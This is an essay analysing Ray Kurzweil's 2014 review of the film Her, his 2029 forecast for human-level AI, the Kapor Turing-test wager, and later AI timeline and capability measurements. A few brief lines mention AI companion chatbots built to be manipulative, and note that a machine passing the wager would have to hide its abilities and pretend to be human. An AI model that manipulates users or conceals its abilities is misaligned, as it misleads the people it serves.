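# Ray Kurzweil's 2014 review of the film Her and its forecast of a human-level AI companion by 2029

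## What did Kurzweil say about Her?

*Her*, written and directed by Spike Jonze, is a science fiction romance about a man who falls in love with Samantha, an AI operating system that speaks to him through an earpiece. It opened in American cinemas in December 2013. In February 2014, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil reviewed it on his website, in a piece now titled *Our personal AI companions of the future* in his archive. He liked the film but disputed some of its technology, and he estimated that an AI like Samantha would exist in 2029.

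Kurzweil turned 66 that month. He had spent much of his career on software that reads printed text, synthesizes speech and recognizes speech, but by then he was better known for his books of prediction, including *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). When he reviewed the film, he was a director of engineering at Google, which had hired him at the end of 2012 to work on getting computers to understand ordinary language.

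Kurzweil used the phrase "human-level AI" for what Samantha requires, which roughly means AI that can do what a person can do mentally. Researchers define the term in different ways. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, defines it as machines that can collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks. That definition does not require a machine to be lovable. An older measure is the Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil relies on that test elsewhere but does not mention it in the review.

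Kurzweil also could not have mentioned large language models, the technology that now prompts comparisons with Samantha. A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots since 2022 run on such models. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), a paper about what kind of self such a system could have, says that Samantha "presciently resembles" a large language model. It also says that Samantha knows how many conversations she is holding at once, whereas the copies of a chatbot that serve different users cannot access one another's memories.

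### The film, and what Jonze had read

Theodore Twombly (Joaquin Phoenix) lives in a near-future Los Angeles and writes personal letters for people who can't write their own. He is lonely and keeps putting off signing his divorce papers. He buys a new operating system that adapts to its user and asks for a female voice, and it names itself Samantha (Scarlett Johansson). She helps him with his work and his moods, and later gets a publisher to accept a book of his letters. After a blind date ends badly for him, he and Samantha have sex by voice alone and become a couple. His friend Amy, who has also befriended an operating system, encourages him, but his estranged wife, Catherine, is appalled.

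Samantha's lack of a body troubles them both. She recruits a volunteer, Isabella, to stand in for her physically while wearing a tiny camera on her face, but Theodore finds the encounter too strange to go through with. Samantha and other operating systems then build a "hyper-intelligent" version of the dead philosopher Alan Watts. She goes offline for an upgrade that lets the systems run without matter. She admits that she is talking with thousands of other people and has fallen in love with hundreds of them. Finally, all the operating systems leave for somewhere she says Theodore could not understand. He writes Catherine a letter to apologize and thank her, and in the last scene he and Amy sit on a roof and watch the sun rise.

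Jonze first had the idea for *Her* in the early 2000s, when he tried an online chat program that thrilled him for about twenty seconds and then fell apart. In *Spike Jonze on getting to know Her* (2013), he told an interviewer that he had read Kurzweil by the time he was working out the details, and that he took many notes on artificial intelligence and watched TED talks about the brain. *Spike Jonze imagines the future of artificial intelligence* (Iezzi, 2013) also lists Kurzweil among the thinkers Jonze read at the start, and adds that Jonze and his team cared less about scientific authenticity than about what worked for the relationship.

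It is harder to say how much Kurzweil influenced the film. *Why Her might be totally right about everyday life in the future* (2014) describes Jonze "poring over" the work of Kurzweil and other futurists to decide how Samantha should operate, before concluding that he was making a film about people. In *Operating system with heart powers Her* (2014), Jonze acknowledged some inspiration from Kurzweil but said that technology had become background: "I was always trying to write a relationship movie."

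Kurzweil was reviewing a film that he had influenced. Where the film agrees with his picture of the future, the agreement is weak evidence for that picture, because Jonze partly got it from him. Kurzweil noticed some of the overlap. He remarked that he had written about the idea behind the Watts episode, in which AIs reconstruct a dead person from writings and memories, but he did not mention that Jonze had been reading his work.

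### The review

Kurzweil opened with the idea he admired most, that a software program "can — will — be believably human and lovable". He called this a breakthrough for films about the future and compared it to *The Matrix*, which he thought had done the same for virtual reality. He also discussed Jonze's first feature, *Being John Malkovich*, whose characters see the world through another man's eyes. He wrote that displays worn on the eye would soon make that possible, and that nanobots (microscopic robots) in the brain would extend it to all the senses in about the 2030s.

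Kurzweil praised the script, the directing and the two leads, and he took the romance seriously. Theodore and Samantha comfort each other, argue and have sex, "at least of the phone sex variety". He wrote that Catherine sees Theodore as someone like the hero of *Lars and the Real Girl*, who courts a doll while his family plays along. Amy considers the relationship normal because she has one too.

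Kurzweil then compared *Her* with *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's 2001 film about a robot child. He thought *A.I.* made a common mistake in films about the future by adding a single advanced technology, human-level cyborgs, to an otherwise unchanged world. He thought *Her* did better because Jonze had placed Samantha in a somewhat futuristic world where such a leap seemed less implausible, though he called it "not completely successful".

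Kurzweil estimated when each of the technologies in Her would be plausible. He thought the flat-panel displays, notebooks and mobile devices looked like those of 2014. He placed the rude video game character and the pin-sized camera around 2020, "give or take a couple of years". He assigned Samantha, the AI companion, to 2029, by which time he thought "the leap to human-level AI" would be believable enough.

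Kurzweil's forecast is a single seventeen-word sentence in the review. He attached no probability to it and described no test that Samantha's real counterpart would have to pass. He had just allowed a margin of a couple of years in his forecast for the camera, but he did not repeat it here. *Forecasting AI Progress*, by contrast, gives a 50% probability of human-level machine intelligence by 2060 and defines the term. Kurzweil was more loosely placing parts of the film on a timeline he had already worked out in his books. Later in the review he mentioned the year again as a condition, writing "If human-level AI is feasible around 2029". He used his most confident wording for artificial touch, which he said would "certainly be completely convincing" by the time an AI at Samantha's level was feasible.

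Kurzweil's first objection was that Samantha, the film's AI, has no body. Much of the drama depends on this, but he called it "an unrealistic notion" and argued, "If she can have a voice, she can have a body." He wrote that lens-mounted displays could project an image of her onto Theodore's retinas. For touch, he pointed to crude devices that already let people shake hands or kiss at a distance. He had also filed patents on a system with a physical intermediary that neither partner perceives directly, so that each feels only the other. He expected that nanobots would eventually supply every sense from inside the brain. He found the episode with the human surrogate plausible but roundabout.

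Kurzweil also thought Samantha develops too fast. His law of accelerating returns is the claim that information technologies improve exponentially, which would mean that a human-level AI of about 2029 roughly doubles in capability each year. The story seems to take a year or less, so she should end the film about twice as capable as she began it. Instead, by then she is speaking of "infinite spaces between the words" and holding thousands of conversations at once.

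Kurzweil also argued that even if Samantha advanced that quickly, she would not have to leave. As she became more capable, Theodore would take up less of her attention, until she could maintain the relationship with a trivial part of herself. She began as his administrative assistant and therapist, and he still needs both. Kurzweil found the ending dramatically satisfying because it frees Theodore to pursue a "real girl", but he did not find Samantha's explanation for leaving convincing. The film shows only two friends on a roof and does not depict a new romance.

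This last complaint reflected a larger disagreement about where AI leads. Kurzweil did not expect AIs to outpace people, because he expected people to merge with them. He thought the merging had already begun, since implants for Parkinson's disease connect to the brain, and he considered whether a computer sits inside the body or in a pocket "an arbitrary distinction". He compared merging with AI to using the first tool that let someone reach fruit on a higher branch.

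### The predictions for about 2020

The two smaller predictions have come due. A couple of years either side of 2020 gives a window from 2018 to 2022.

Kurzweil was right about how small cameras would become, but too early in expecting a wireless one that could pass for a freckle. In 2019 the chipmaker OmniVision announced an image sensor 0.575 millimetres on a side and a complete camera module, including the lens, that was only slightly wider and still smaller than most pinheads. But the company built it for medical instruments such as endoscopes, and it recorded just 40,000 pixels. It also sent its pictures down a wire, which Isabella's camera does not have. The nearest thing to Isabella's camera in those years was a wireless camera that University of Washington engineers mounted on the back of a live beetle in 2020. It weighed about a quarter of a gram, streamed black-and-white video to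 a phone at one to five frames a second, and would not have passed for a freckle. The face cameras sold in those years, such as Snap's Spectacles from 2016 and the Ray-Ban and Facebook glasses from 2021, were built into the frames.

The game character, voiced by Jonze, is a small alien who swears at Theodore and argues with him. Games had contained insulting characters for decades, but their lines were scripted. A character that could answer whatever the player said would have been new in 2014. The developer Nick Walton released a text-based version, *AI Dungeon*, in 2019, within the forecast window. Players could type anything, and an early large language model wrote what happened next, though it often lost track of the story.

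Game characters that could talk aloud took longer. In May 2023, the chipmaker Nvidia demonstrated one that held a spoken conversation. Two years later, Epic Games added a Darth Vader who answered players in speech to *Fortnite*, one of the most popular games in the world. Players got him to swear almost at once, which Epic treated as a fault and quickly released a fix for. A foul-mouthed character that talks back therefore reached a mass audience about three years after the end of the period Kurzweil had predicted.

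### When it appeared, and how the press told it

The archived copy of the review is dated 1 January 2013, which cannot be right because *Her* premiered on 12 October 2013. Kurzweil's list of related reading also includes *The science of 'Her'* (Popper, 2013), a feature The Verge published on 16 December that year. Another index page of the archive, the Kurzweil Library's *film reviews*, labels the piece "vintage" and gives no year.

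The review most likely went up in February 2014, not long before the 18th. The Kurzweil Library's dated list of articles about its founder includes no report of the review among its entries for 6 to 13 February, then one on each of 18, 19 and 20 February. Outlets that cover films and gadgets seldom wait long to report a story like this. The January date is probably a placeholder attached to the year of the film.

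The Verge published the first of those reports, *Celebrated futurist Ray Kurzweil thinks Her will be a reality by 2029*. Souppouris (2014) was more careful in the text than in the headline, writing that companions with a similar capacity to Samantha "could become reality within 15 years". SlashFilm followed a day later with *Futurist Ray Kurzweil Believes Spike Jonze's 'Her' Could Be A Reality*, which described the prospect as "a virtual Scarlett Johansson of your very own". In the Guardian's *Computer dating*, Child (2014) wrote that AI dating "might be possible by 2029".

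TheWrap's *'Her'-Style A.I. Girlfriend Could Be Available in 15 Years, Famed Inventor Says* (2014) strayed furthest from the original. Kurzweil had given a year in which human-level AI would be believable, but the headline gave a date when an AI girlfriend could be available as a product. The difference matters when checking the forecast, because a company could sell an AI girlfriend long before anyone had built a human-level AI. TheWrap did quote his sentence in full below the headline, as did SlashFilm.

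The press reported his objections less fully. SlashFilm covered all of them, including his objection to the ending. ShortList's *expert claims her could really happen* said that his "only problem is the timing", but three sentences later it mentioned another objection, that he thought Samantha would have a body.

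## Why 2029, and what would count as being right?

Kurzweil's 2029 date comes from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by then. He bet on the prediction in 2002 and repeated it in *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005.

Few researchers shared Kurzweil's view in 1999. In a 2024 Science Friday radio interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he recalled a Stanford conference where everyone agreed that computers would reach human-level intelligence, but the average estimate was a hundred years and he was the only one who said thirty.

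### From a price to a date

The law of accelerating returns starts with the price of computation. Kurzweil takes the best machine of each period and works out how many calculations per second one dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. In 1939 a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second, or about one every forty hours. The latest figure he gave in the interview was 135 billion per second.

Kurzweil plots these figures on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the page multiplies the number by ten. Anything that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line on such a graph, and he extends that line into the future. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) puts the current doubling time at about sixteen months. He attributes the steady growth to feedback, in which each generation of technology makes the next easier to design. Because relays gave way to transistors and then to integrated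 circuits, he expects the trend to continue after transistors can shrink no further.

He then needs an estimate of how many calculations per second a human brain performs. The hardware catches up in the year when the line reaches that number:

year of match = starting year + doubling time × log₂(brain's speed ÷ speed the money buys at the start)

Kurzweil has greatly lowered his estimate of the brain's speed. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the page that records his wager, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 operations per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, the same figure as in his 1999 book. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reports that his 2005 book estimated 10²⁶ for all living people, or roughly 10¹⁶ each. In the 2024 interview, he said that about a trillion (10¹²) would be enough.

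The 2024 figure is 20,000 times lower than the 1999 figure. At sixteen months per doubling, a cut of that size should bring the date forward by about nineteen years, but Kurzweil kept it at 2029. The table below starts from 135 billion calculations per dollar in 2023, the last year on his graph, and projects forward using his doubling time.

| When he gave the estimate | Brain's speed, in calculations per second | Year $1 buys it | Year $1,000 buys it |
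|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 and 2002 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2046 | 2033 |
| 2005 | about 10¹⁶ | 2045 | 2031 |
| 2024 | about 10¹² | 2027 | 2014 |

The choice of budget moves the date by about another thirteen years. Kurzweil considered how much computing power $1,000 would buy in his 2005 book, and how much one dollar would buy in the 2024 interview. A company that trains AI can spend far more than either. His 2024 book mentions a Google cloud machine that could carry out 26 billion billion operations per second in 2023, more than a thousand times his highest estimate for a brain.

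In the interview, he also described the growth since 1939 as 75-quadrillionfold, but the two figures he had just given make it about 19-quadrillionfold. If the larger number is right, a dollar already bought about half a trillion calculations per second, one doubling short of his trillion.

The graph supports the rough claim that brain-scale computing power would become cheap in the first decades of this century, but it does not point to 2029 specifically. In 2002 Kurzweil expected ordinary silicon chips to match the brain's computing power before 2020, which left about a decade to develop the software.

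### Would the software follow?

The main objection to Kurzweil's method is that having enough hardware does not produce the software. He accepted that premise. He wrote in 2002 that without the right methods the result would be "extremely fast calculators", and in the 2005 book he called hardware "necessary but not sufficient".

He replied that scientists would copy the methods from the brain. They had already modelled about two dozen of its several hundred regions, and brain scanners were improving exponentially. He expected scanners the size of blood cells to travel through the brain's capillaries within 20 to 25 years. He also argued that the brain's initial design must be fairly simple, because the human genome holds only about 23 million bytes once repetition is removed, less than Microsoft Word. Most of a brain's complexity comes from learning, which a machine could also do.

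AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, found that Kurzweil argued that understanding of the brain was growing fast but never measured that growth in years or compared it with the growth in hardware. A collection of brain scans could double every year without anyone knowing how many doublings are needed to understand the brain.

Mitchell Kapor, his opponent in the wager, objected instead that people learn mostly from experience, and that much of what they know about bodies, senses and feelings never gets written down. In his view, a computer that had scanned a library would be a kind of "idiot savant", and a good judge would recognize it as a machine. Kurzweil (2002) called Kapor's essay a "thorough and concise statement of the classic arguments" in *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*.

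Large language models came from training on text, not from scanning brains. This is closer to another part of Kurzweil's 2002 argument, that an AI with basic language skills could educate itself by reading all of human literature and millions of websites. Kapor doubted that reading could teach a machine enough to pass for a person, but *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reports that language models have since passed Turing tests shorter than the one in the wager.

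Kurzweil now gives a better answer to the software objection. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he recalls visiting Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network, in 1964. Rosenblatt told him that stacking many layers of the network should overcome its limits, but died before he could test the idea. Many-layered networks needed more computing power and data than anyone could then afford. Between 1969 and 2016, the computing power that a dollar bought rose about 2.8 billion times, and these networks began to work. On this account, cheaper hardware helped to produce the software, which makes the graph more relevant than it looked in 2002. But Kurzweil gave this explanation after the fact, and he had forecast a different route to the software.

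### The wager with Kapor

Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Theirs was the first bet that the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that encourages long-term thinking, set out to administer. The $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

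Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, did not specify how long the conversations should last or how expert the judges should be. Kurzweil filled in those details in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). A committee of three runs the test: Kurzweil or his delegate, Kapor or his delegate, and a third person the other two choose. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", who do not know the judges and who compete against one computer.

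Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours each, so one trial takes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. A full session has at least three trials. The humans and the computer may all invent their life stories. No human participant may have machine-enhanced intelligence, and the rules count an external computer as an enhancement.

The computer must meet two requirements to pass. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three foils. A computer that all three judges took for a person would therefore still fail if each judge ranked it the least human of the four. The general rules do not specify how many of the trials in a session a computer must pass, so the committee would have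 to decide.

Kurzweil or any member of the committee can call a session early if they find the money. The foundation does not have to hold more than two early sessions before the final one in 2029. No official session appears to have taken place as of December 2026.

Both men have treated the rules strictly. In June 2014, four months after the review of *Her*, news spread that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test while posing as a 13-year-old writing in a second language. When the foundation asked on Twitter whether this settled the bet, Kapor answered "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Kurzweil agreed, and *Ray Kurzweil and others say Turing test not passed* quotes his earlier prediction that machines able to pass "will not arrive on a single day" and that knowledgeable observers would debunk the first claims.

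Forecasters lean towards Kurzweil, though how strongly varies by question. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the wager to users of the forecasting site Metaculus. On 30 October 2025, 525 forecasters together put the chance that an AI would do so at 85%. On a related Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), the forecast that month was 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

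Forecasts were less certain on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Its market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. Another market, listed beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, gave AI a 52% chance in November 2025 of passing by the end of 2029. All these figures are at least a year old.

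Some of the remaining doubt has little to do with how capable AI will be. The 60% market pays out only if the foundation declares Kurzweil the winner, so someone has to hold a session and enter a suitable machine. On Manifold's *AGI When?*, a trader argued that nobody would train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, so "by the letter, Kurzweil should lose". Kurzweil acknowledges a version of this problem in his 2024 book, where he writes that a machine would have to hide many of its abilities to pass, because solving any maths problem instantly would give it away.

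### Three ways to read the forecast

Kurzweil's sentence about Samantha could be a forecast of human-level AI in general, of a companion that people find believable and lovable, or of a machine that could win his wager. He probably expected all three at about the same time. He wrote in 2002 that no set of tricks would let a machine pass a well-designed Turing test without fully human intelligence. He also thought that if a machine passed, people might call it "he" or "she" and would treat it as conscious whether or not philosophers agreed.

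But a lovable companion could arrive well before human-level AI. The judges in the wager spend their two hours trying to identify the computer, whereas Theodore wants company and knows from the start that Samantha is software. Someone can grow fond of a companion that listens well and remembers what it hears, even if it could not do most people's jobs.

Human-level AI could also arrive without anyone winning the bet, because its makers might train it to be honest about what it is or never enter it. It might not be a good companion either, since a company could build a system that does the work of an engineer or a lawyer but give it no warmth, or forbid it to take part in a romance.

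Whether a machine could win the wager without human-level intelligence is more contested. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that some people think language models have passed the Turing test and are therefore intelligent, others agree that they have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and still others deny that they have passed. The wager is harder than most versions of the test, but it is still a text conversation, so it does not test whether a machine can speak, manage someone's email or keep up a relationship for months, all of which Samantha does.

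The review's wording suggests that the forecast is about human-level AI in general, because Kurzweil gave 2029 as the date for that and gave no separate date for a lovable companion.

### Kurzweil's later statements and the rival timelines

Kurzweil has kept the year but changed what he says will happen in it. In the 2024 interview he described AGI (artificial general intelligence) as the point where "basically a computer can do anything a human can do". He saw no reason to change his prediction but added that it would probably happen sooner. A summary of a 2025 interview, TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, gives his definition as matching "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time". No human can do that, and Samantha would not need to in order to edit letters, sort out Theodore's files and be good company.

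In a conversation published in June 2026, Kurzweil again kept to 2029. According to the automatic transcript, which sometimes confuses the speakers, he said that AI still lacked an understanding of physics and capable robots. Samantha needs neither, since nothing she does for Theodore depends on handling objects. So by his later standard, Kurzweil could miss his date for AGI even if an AI like Samantha existed by then.

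Other forecasters have moved much closer to Kurzweil's date. He writes in his 2024 book that the consensus on Metaculus was between the 2040s and the 2050s when he began drafting, reached 2029 in May 2022 and later went as early as 2026. He joked that this put him in the "slow-timelines camp".

A panel surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026 still gave dates much later than 2029. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, gave 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% and 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, and the chance by 2029 is lower.

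The panel's milestone differs from Kurzweil's. In every mainly non-physical occupation, its AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. That is much harder than matching an ordinary person, though it may be easier than matching the best expert in every field. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour, whereas Kurzweil sets no such limit on price. The panel's date is when most of its members agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after someone builds it. Robots do not count towards the panel's milestone, although they were part of what was missing in the June conversation.

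A shared definition would reduce the disagreement but not end it. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen argues in *The Case for Artificial General Intelligence*, a lecture for the Osher Lifelong Learning Institute, that AGI has already arrived by reasonable standards, including Turing's. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist Quiggin (2026) reprinted his sceptical review of Kurzweil's 2005 book under the line "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away".

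Some evidence suggests the panel is too cautious. Its median expert also forecast that by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had already made most of the progress the experts expected for the year, with more than seven months left.

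## Do his objections to the film hold up?

### A body for Samantha

The film already contains technology that could presumably have given Samantha a visible body. Theodore's video game appears in his living room as a three-dimensional projection, and the small alien in it looks at him while swearing at him. Kurzweil did not mention this projection, but it supports his argument better than the retinal displays he proposed, because Jonze had put it in the film.

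Several companies now offer AI companions with faces and bodies. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok a companion called Ani, an anime-style young woman who gestures on the phone screen as she talks. Replika, an older companion app, can overlay its animated characters on the phone's view of the user's room. Kurzweil wrote that a visual presence would be "technically trivial in the future", which is now true on phones.

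Glasses that can show a full-size figure in depth are further off. Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses, which went on sale in September 2025 for $799, show one eye an image about 20 degrees across. A person 1.7 metres tall standing two metres away fills about 46 degrees from head to foot, so the glasses could show roughly the head and shoulders, without depth. Headsets such as Apple's Vision Pro can show a full-size figure in depth, but they cover much of the wearer's face and weigh more than half a kilogram. Mojo Vision, which was building a display into a contact lens, stopped that work in January 2023.

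Kurzweil's argument is weakest on touch. He reasoned that an AI with a voice could have a body too, which assumes that a body can be transmitted like a voice. That works for sight, since a small device can send light to a person as well as sound. But touch requires something that presses on the skin wherever contact happens and pushes back when the person leans on it. Kurzweil's patents use a mannequin or robot for this. A person wearing goggles sees the partner's image where the mannequin stands and can hold the mannequin.

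Isabella, the volunteer in the film, serves much the same purpose as the mannequin. Theodore can't go through with the encounter because he sees a stranger instead of Samantha. Kurzweil's goggles would have hidden Isabella, though Theodore would still have known she was there.

The remote-touch products on sale are crude. Bracelets let a couple send each other vibrations, and a Chinese device from 2023 imitates the pressure and warmth of a kiss with silicone lips. A distant partner can control some sex toys over the internet. The company HaptX sells gloves that press on each hand with more than a hundred air-driven actuators, but they cost thousands of dollars and need a separate compressor. None of these can convincingly imitate a hug, and nobody has built the nanobots that Kurzweil expected to supply touch from inside the brain.

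Kurzweil wrote that touch would "certainly" be convincing by the time an AI like Samantha was feasible. Since 2014, though, AI conversation has improved far more than artificial touch. If such an AI arrives by 2029, it will probably come before a body that anyone could hold, as in the film.

A designer might also leave the body out on purpose. Quartz's *The movie 'Her' imagined perfect AI companions. We built manipulative ones instead* describes a companion device that OpenAI and the designer Jony Ive were reportedly developing in 2025. One person who knew the plans said the aim was "a friend who's a computer who isn't your weird AI girlfriend". A projected image also would not have settled the couple's differences, because Samantha says late in the film that she is glad not to be stuck in a body that will die.

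### How fast she develops

Kurzweil's objection to the pace depends on his yearly doubling. For any steady doubling time:

gain = 2^(time elapsed ÷ doubling time)

At one doubling a year, Samantha would improve by a factor of two over the film's year or so. A thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), or ten years. To fit that into one year, she would need a doubling about every five weeks.

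But some of what Kurzweil counted as rapid evolution doesn't require Samantha to become more capable. She admits that she is talking with 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. Enough copies of the software Theodore installed could hold all those conversations, even if no copy were smarter than the original. Chatbots already answer many people at once by running the same model on many machines.

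METR makes a similar distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describing 1,000 one-hour maths problems as "a 1-hour task done 1000 times". Many people could share that work, whereas each step of a truly long task depends on the steps before it. Samantha's copies would also have to share their memories, which copies of today's chatbots don't do, but even that wouldn't make her a thousand times more intelligent.

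Samantha's remark about the "infinite spaces between the words" may also be about speed. She compares her life with Theodore to a book she loves but is now reading slowly. In their first conversation, she reads a book of baby names in two hundredths of a second. A mind that fast would find his sentences slow from the first day, whatever its intelligence. The upgrade that lets the operating systems run without matter is better evidence for Kurzweil's complaint, because neither copying nor speed explains it.

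In 2014, Kurzweil had no measurements of human-level AI to use. Researchers have since found some AI abilities doubling much faster than once a year. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models plan experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model chose experiments for a fixed coding agent to run, then interpreted the results. They recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. A model that matched that attempt's score in half the computing time would get a 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This efficiency measure had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

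METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. It published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length doubles every 3.6 months.

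| What doubles | Doubling time | Gain in one year | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, in Kurzweil's review | 12 months | 2 times | 10 years |
| Quality of final result, Jaffe and Sherburn | 14.6 months | 1.8 times | 12 years |
| Task length, METR in January 2026 | 131 days | 7 times | 3.6 years |
| Task length, METR in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 3 years |
| Efficiency of experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn | 3.0 months | 16 times | 2.5 years |

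At the fastest of these rates, a thousandfold gain would take two and a half years. Even at the fast end of Jaffe and Sherburn's interval, 1.7 months per doubling, it would take 17 months. So Kurzweil was right that a year is too short, although his own factor of two looks low compared with most of these figures.

But none of the figures measures general capability. Both of Jaffe and Sherburn's rates come from the same experiments. Models quickly learned to match the experts with less computing time, but the quality of their final results rose much more slowly and did not accelerate. The researchers also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and none contained a component new to the research literature.

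METR found a similar gap in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests, but its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at marking philosophical arguments.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic problem than uneven progress. He argues that nobody has a scale on which "twice as capable" means anything definite. He compares this to temperature, where 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C because zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary. If task length measured capability directly, he writes, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything before it.

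METR's trend in task length is still solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the trend doesn't show how much cleverer Samantha should be by the end of the film. Kurzweil's yearly doubling doesn't show this either, because he did not say what he was measuring.

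A better defence of the film's pace is that Samantha and the other operating systems write their own upgrade. AIs that improve AI could shorten the doubling time itself. If the first doubling took three months and each later one took half as long as the one before, ten doublings would take just under six months, well within the period the film covers.

Something like this may be beginning. METR examined Anthropic's research from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted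 most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A doubled rate is still far from the repeated halving in the example above. But it weakens Kurzweil's objection, which assumed that human-level AI would keep to a yearly doubling even after it could work on its own successors.

### Why she leaves

Kurzweil's objection to the ending rests on the premises that Theodore takes up a shrinking share of Samantha's capacity and that he still needs her. If he took up all of her capacity at the start, he would take up less than a thousandth of it after it doubled ten times.

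The premises show that Samantha could stay using almost none of her capacity, but that alone doesn't give her a reason to stay. Theodore's need is a reason only if she cares about him or has to work for him. The film shows that she cares, since she tells him she loves him even as she leaves. If staying takes so little, even a little love should be enough to keep her. Kurzweil's argument is therefore stronger than it first looks, and anyone defending the ending has to show that staying would burden her in some way other than using her capacity.

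Samantha could have several reasons for leaving. Perhaps neither she nor Theodore wants a romance that gets a thousandth of her attention, and he is already hurt to learn that she loves 641 others. She may think he will do better among people, and after she goes he does write to Catherine and seek out Amy. Or she may be unable to reach him from wherever she is going.

Samantha could still have left a copy behind. The economist Robin Hanson complained in *Her Isn't Realistic* (2014), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the AIs "refuse to leave copies to stay with humans". With a copy in her place, Samantha wouldn't have to give up even the thousandth. But the copy would have her feelings and might soon want to leave too, unless someone stopped it from learning, which would leave Theodore living with a Samantha who could never change.

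Jonze told a technology conference in June 2026 that he had wanted the audience to feel Samantha's autonomy, according to Gizmodo's *Spike Jonze, Filmmaker Behind ‘Her,’ Warns of ‘Manipulative’ AI Chatbot Design*. He considered today's chatbots similar to Samantha only "on the surface". If she stayed merely because Theodore had a use for her, she would be closer to the product he bought. The film hardly mentions the company that sold her, which would have had good reason to restore its product from a backup.

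In real life, companies have decided when to withdraw AI companions. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model many users had grown attached to, from ChatGPT in August 2025. After an outcry, it brought the model back for paying customers within days, then removed it again in February 2026. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Gizmodo reports that some people grieved when they lost it.

Both of Kurzweil's premises more or less held for those users. They still wanted the companion, and serving them must have taken a small part of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o anyway because the company controlled the decision and had other priorities, not because the model had outgrown its users.

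Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, shows what can happen when the company behind a companion app fails. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale still needs court approval. The buyer plans to keep the service running, and adult users will keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts of under-18s will not transfer.

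So most of these companions are staying and changing owners, along with everything their users told them. In *Her*, Theodore loses Samantha, but nobody sells their conversations. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block a sale. They said the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors.

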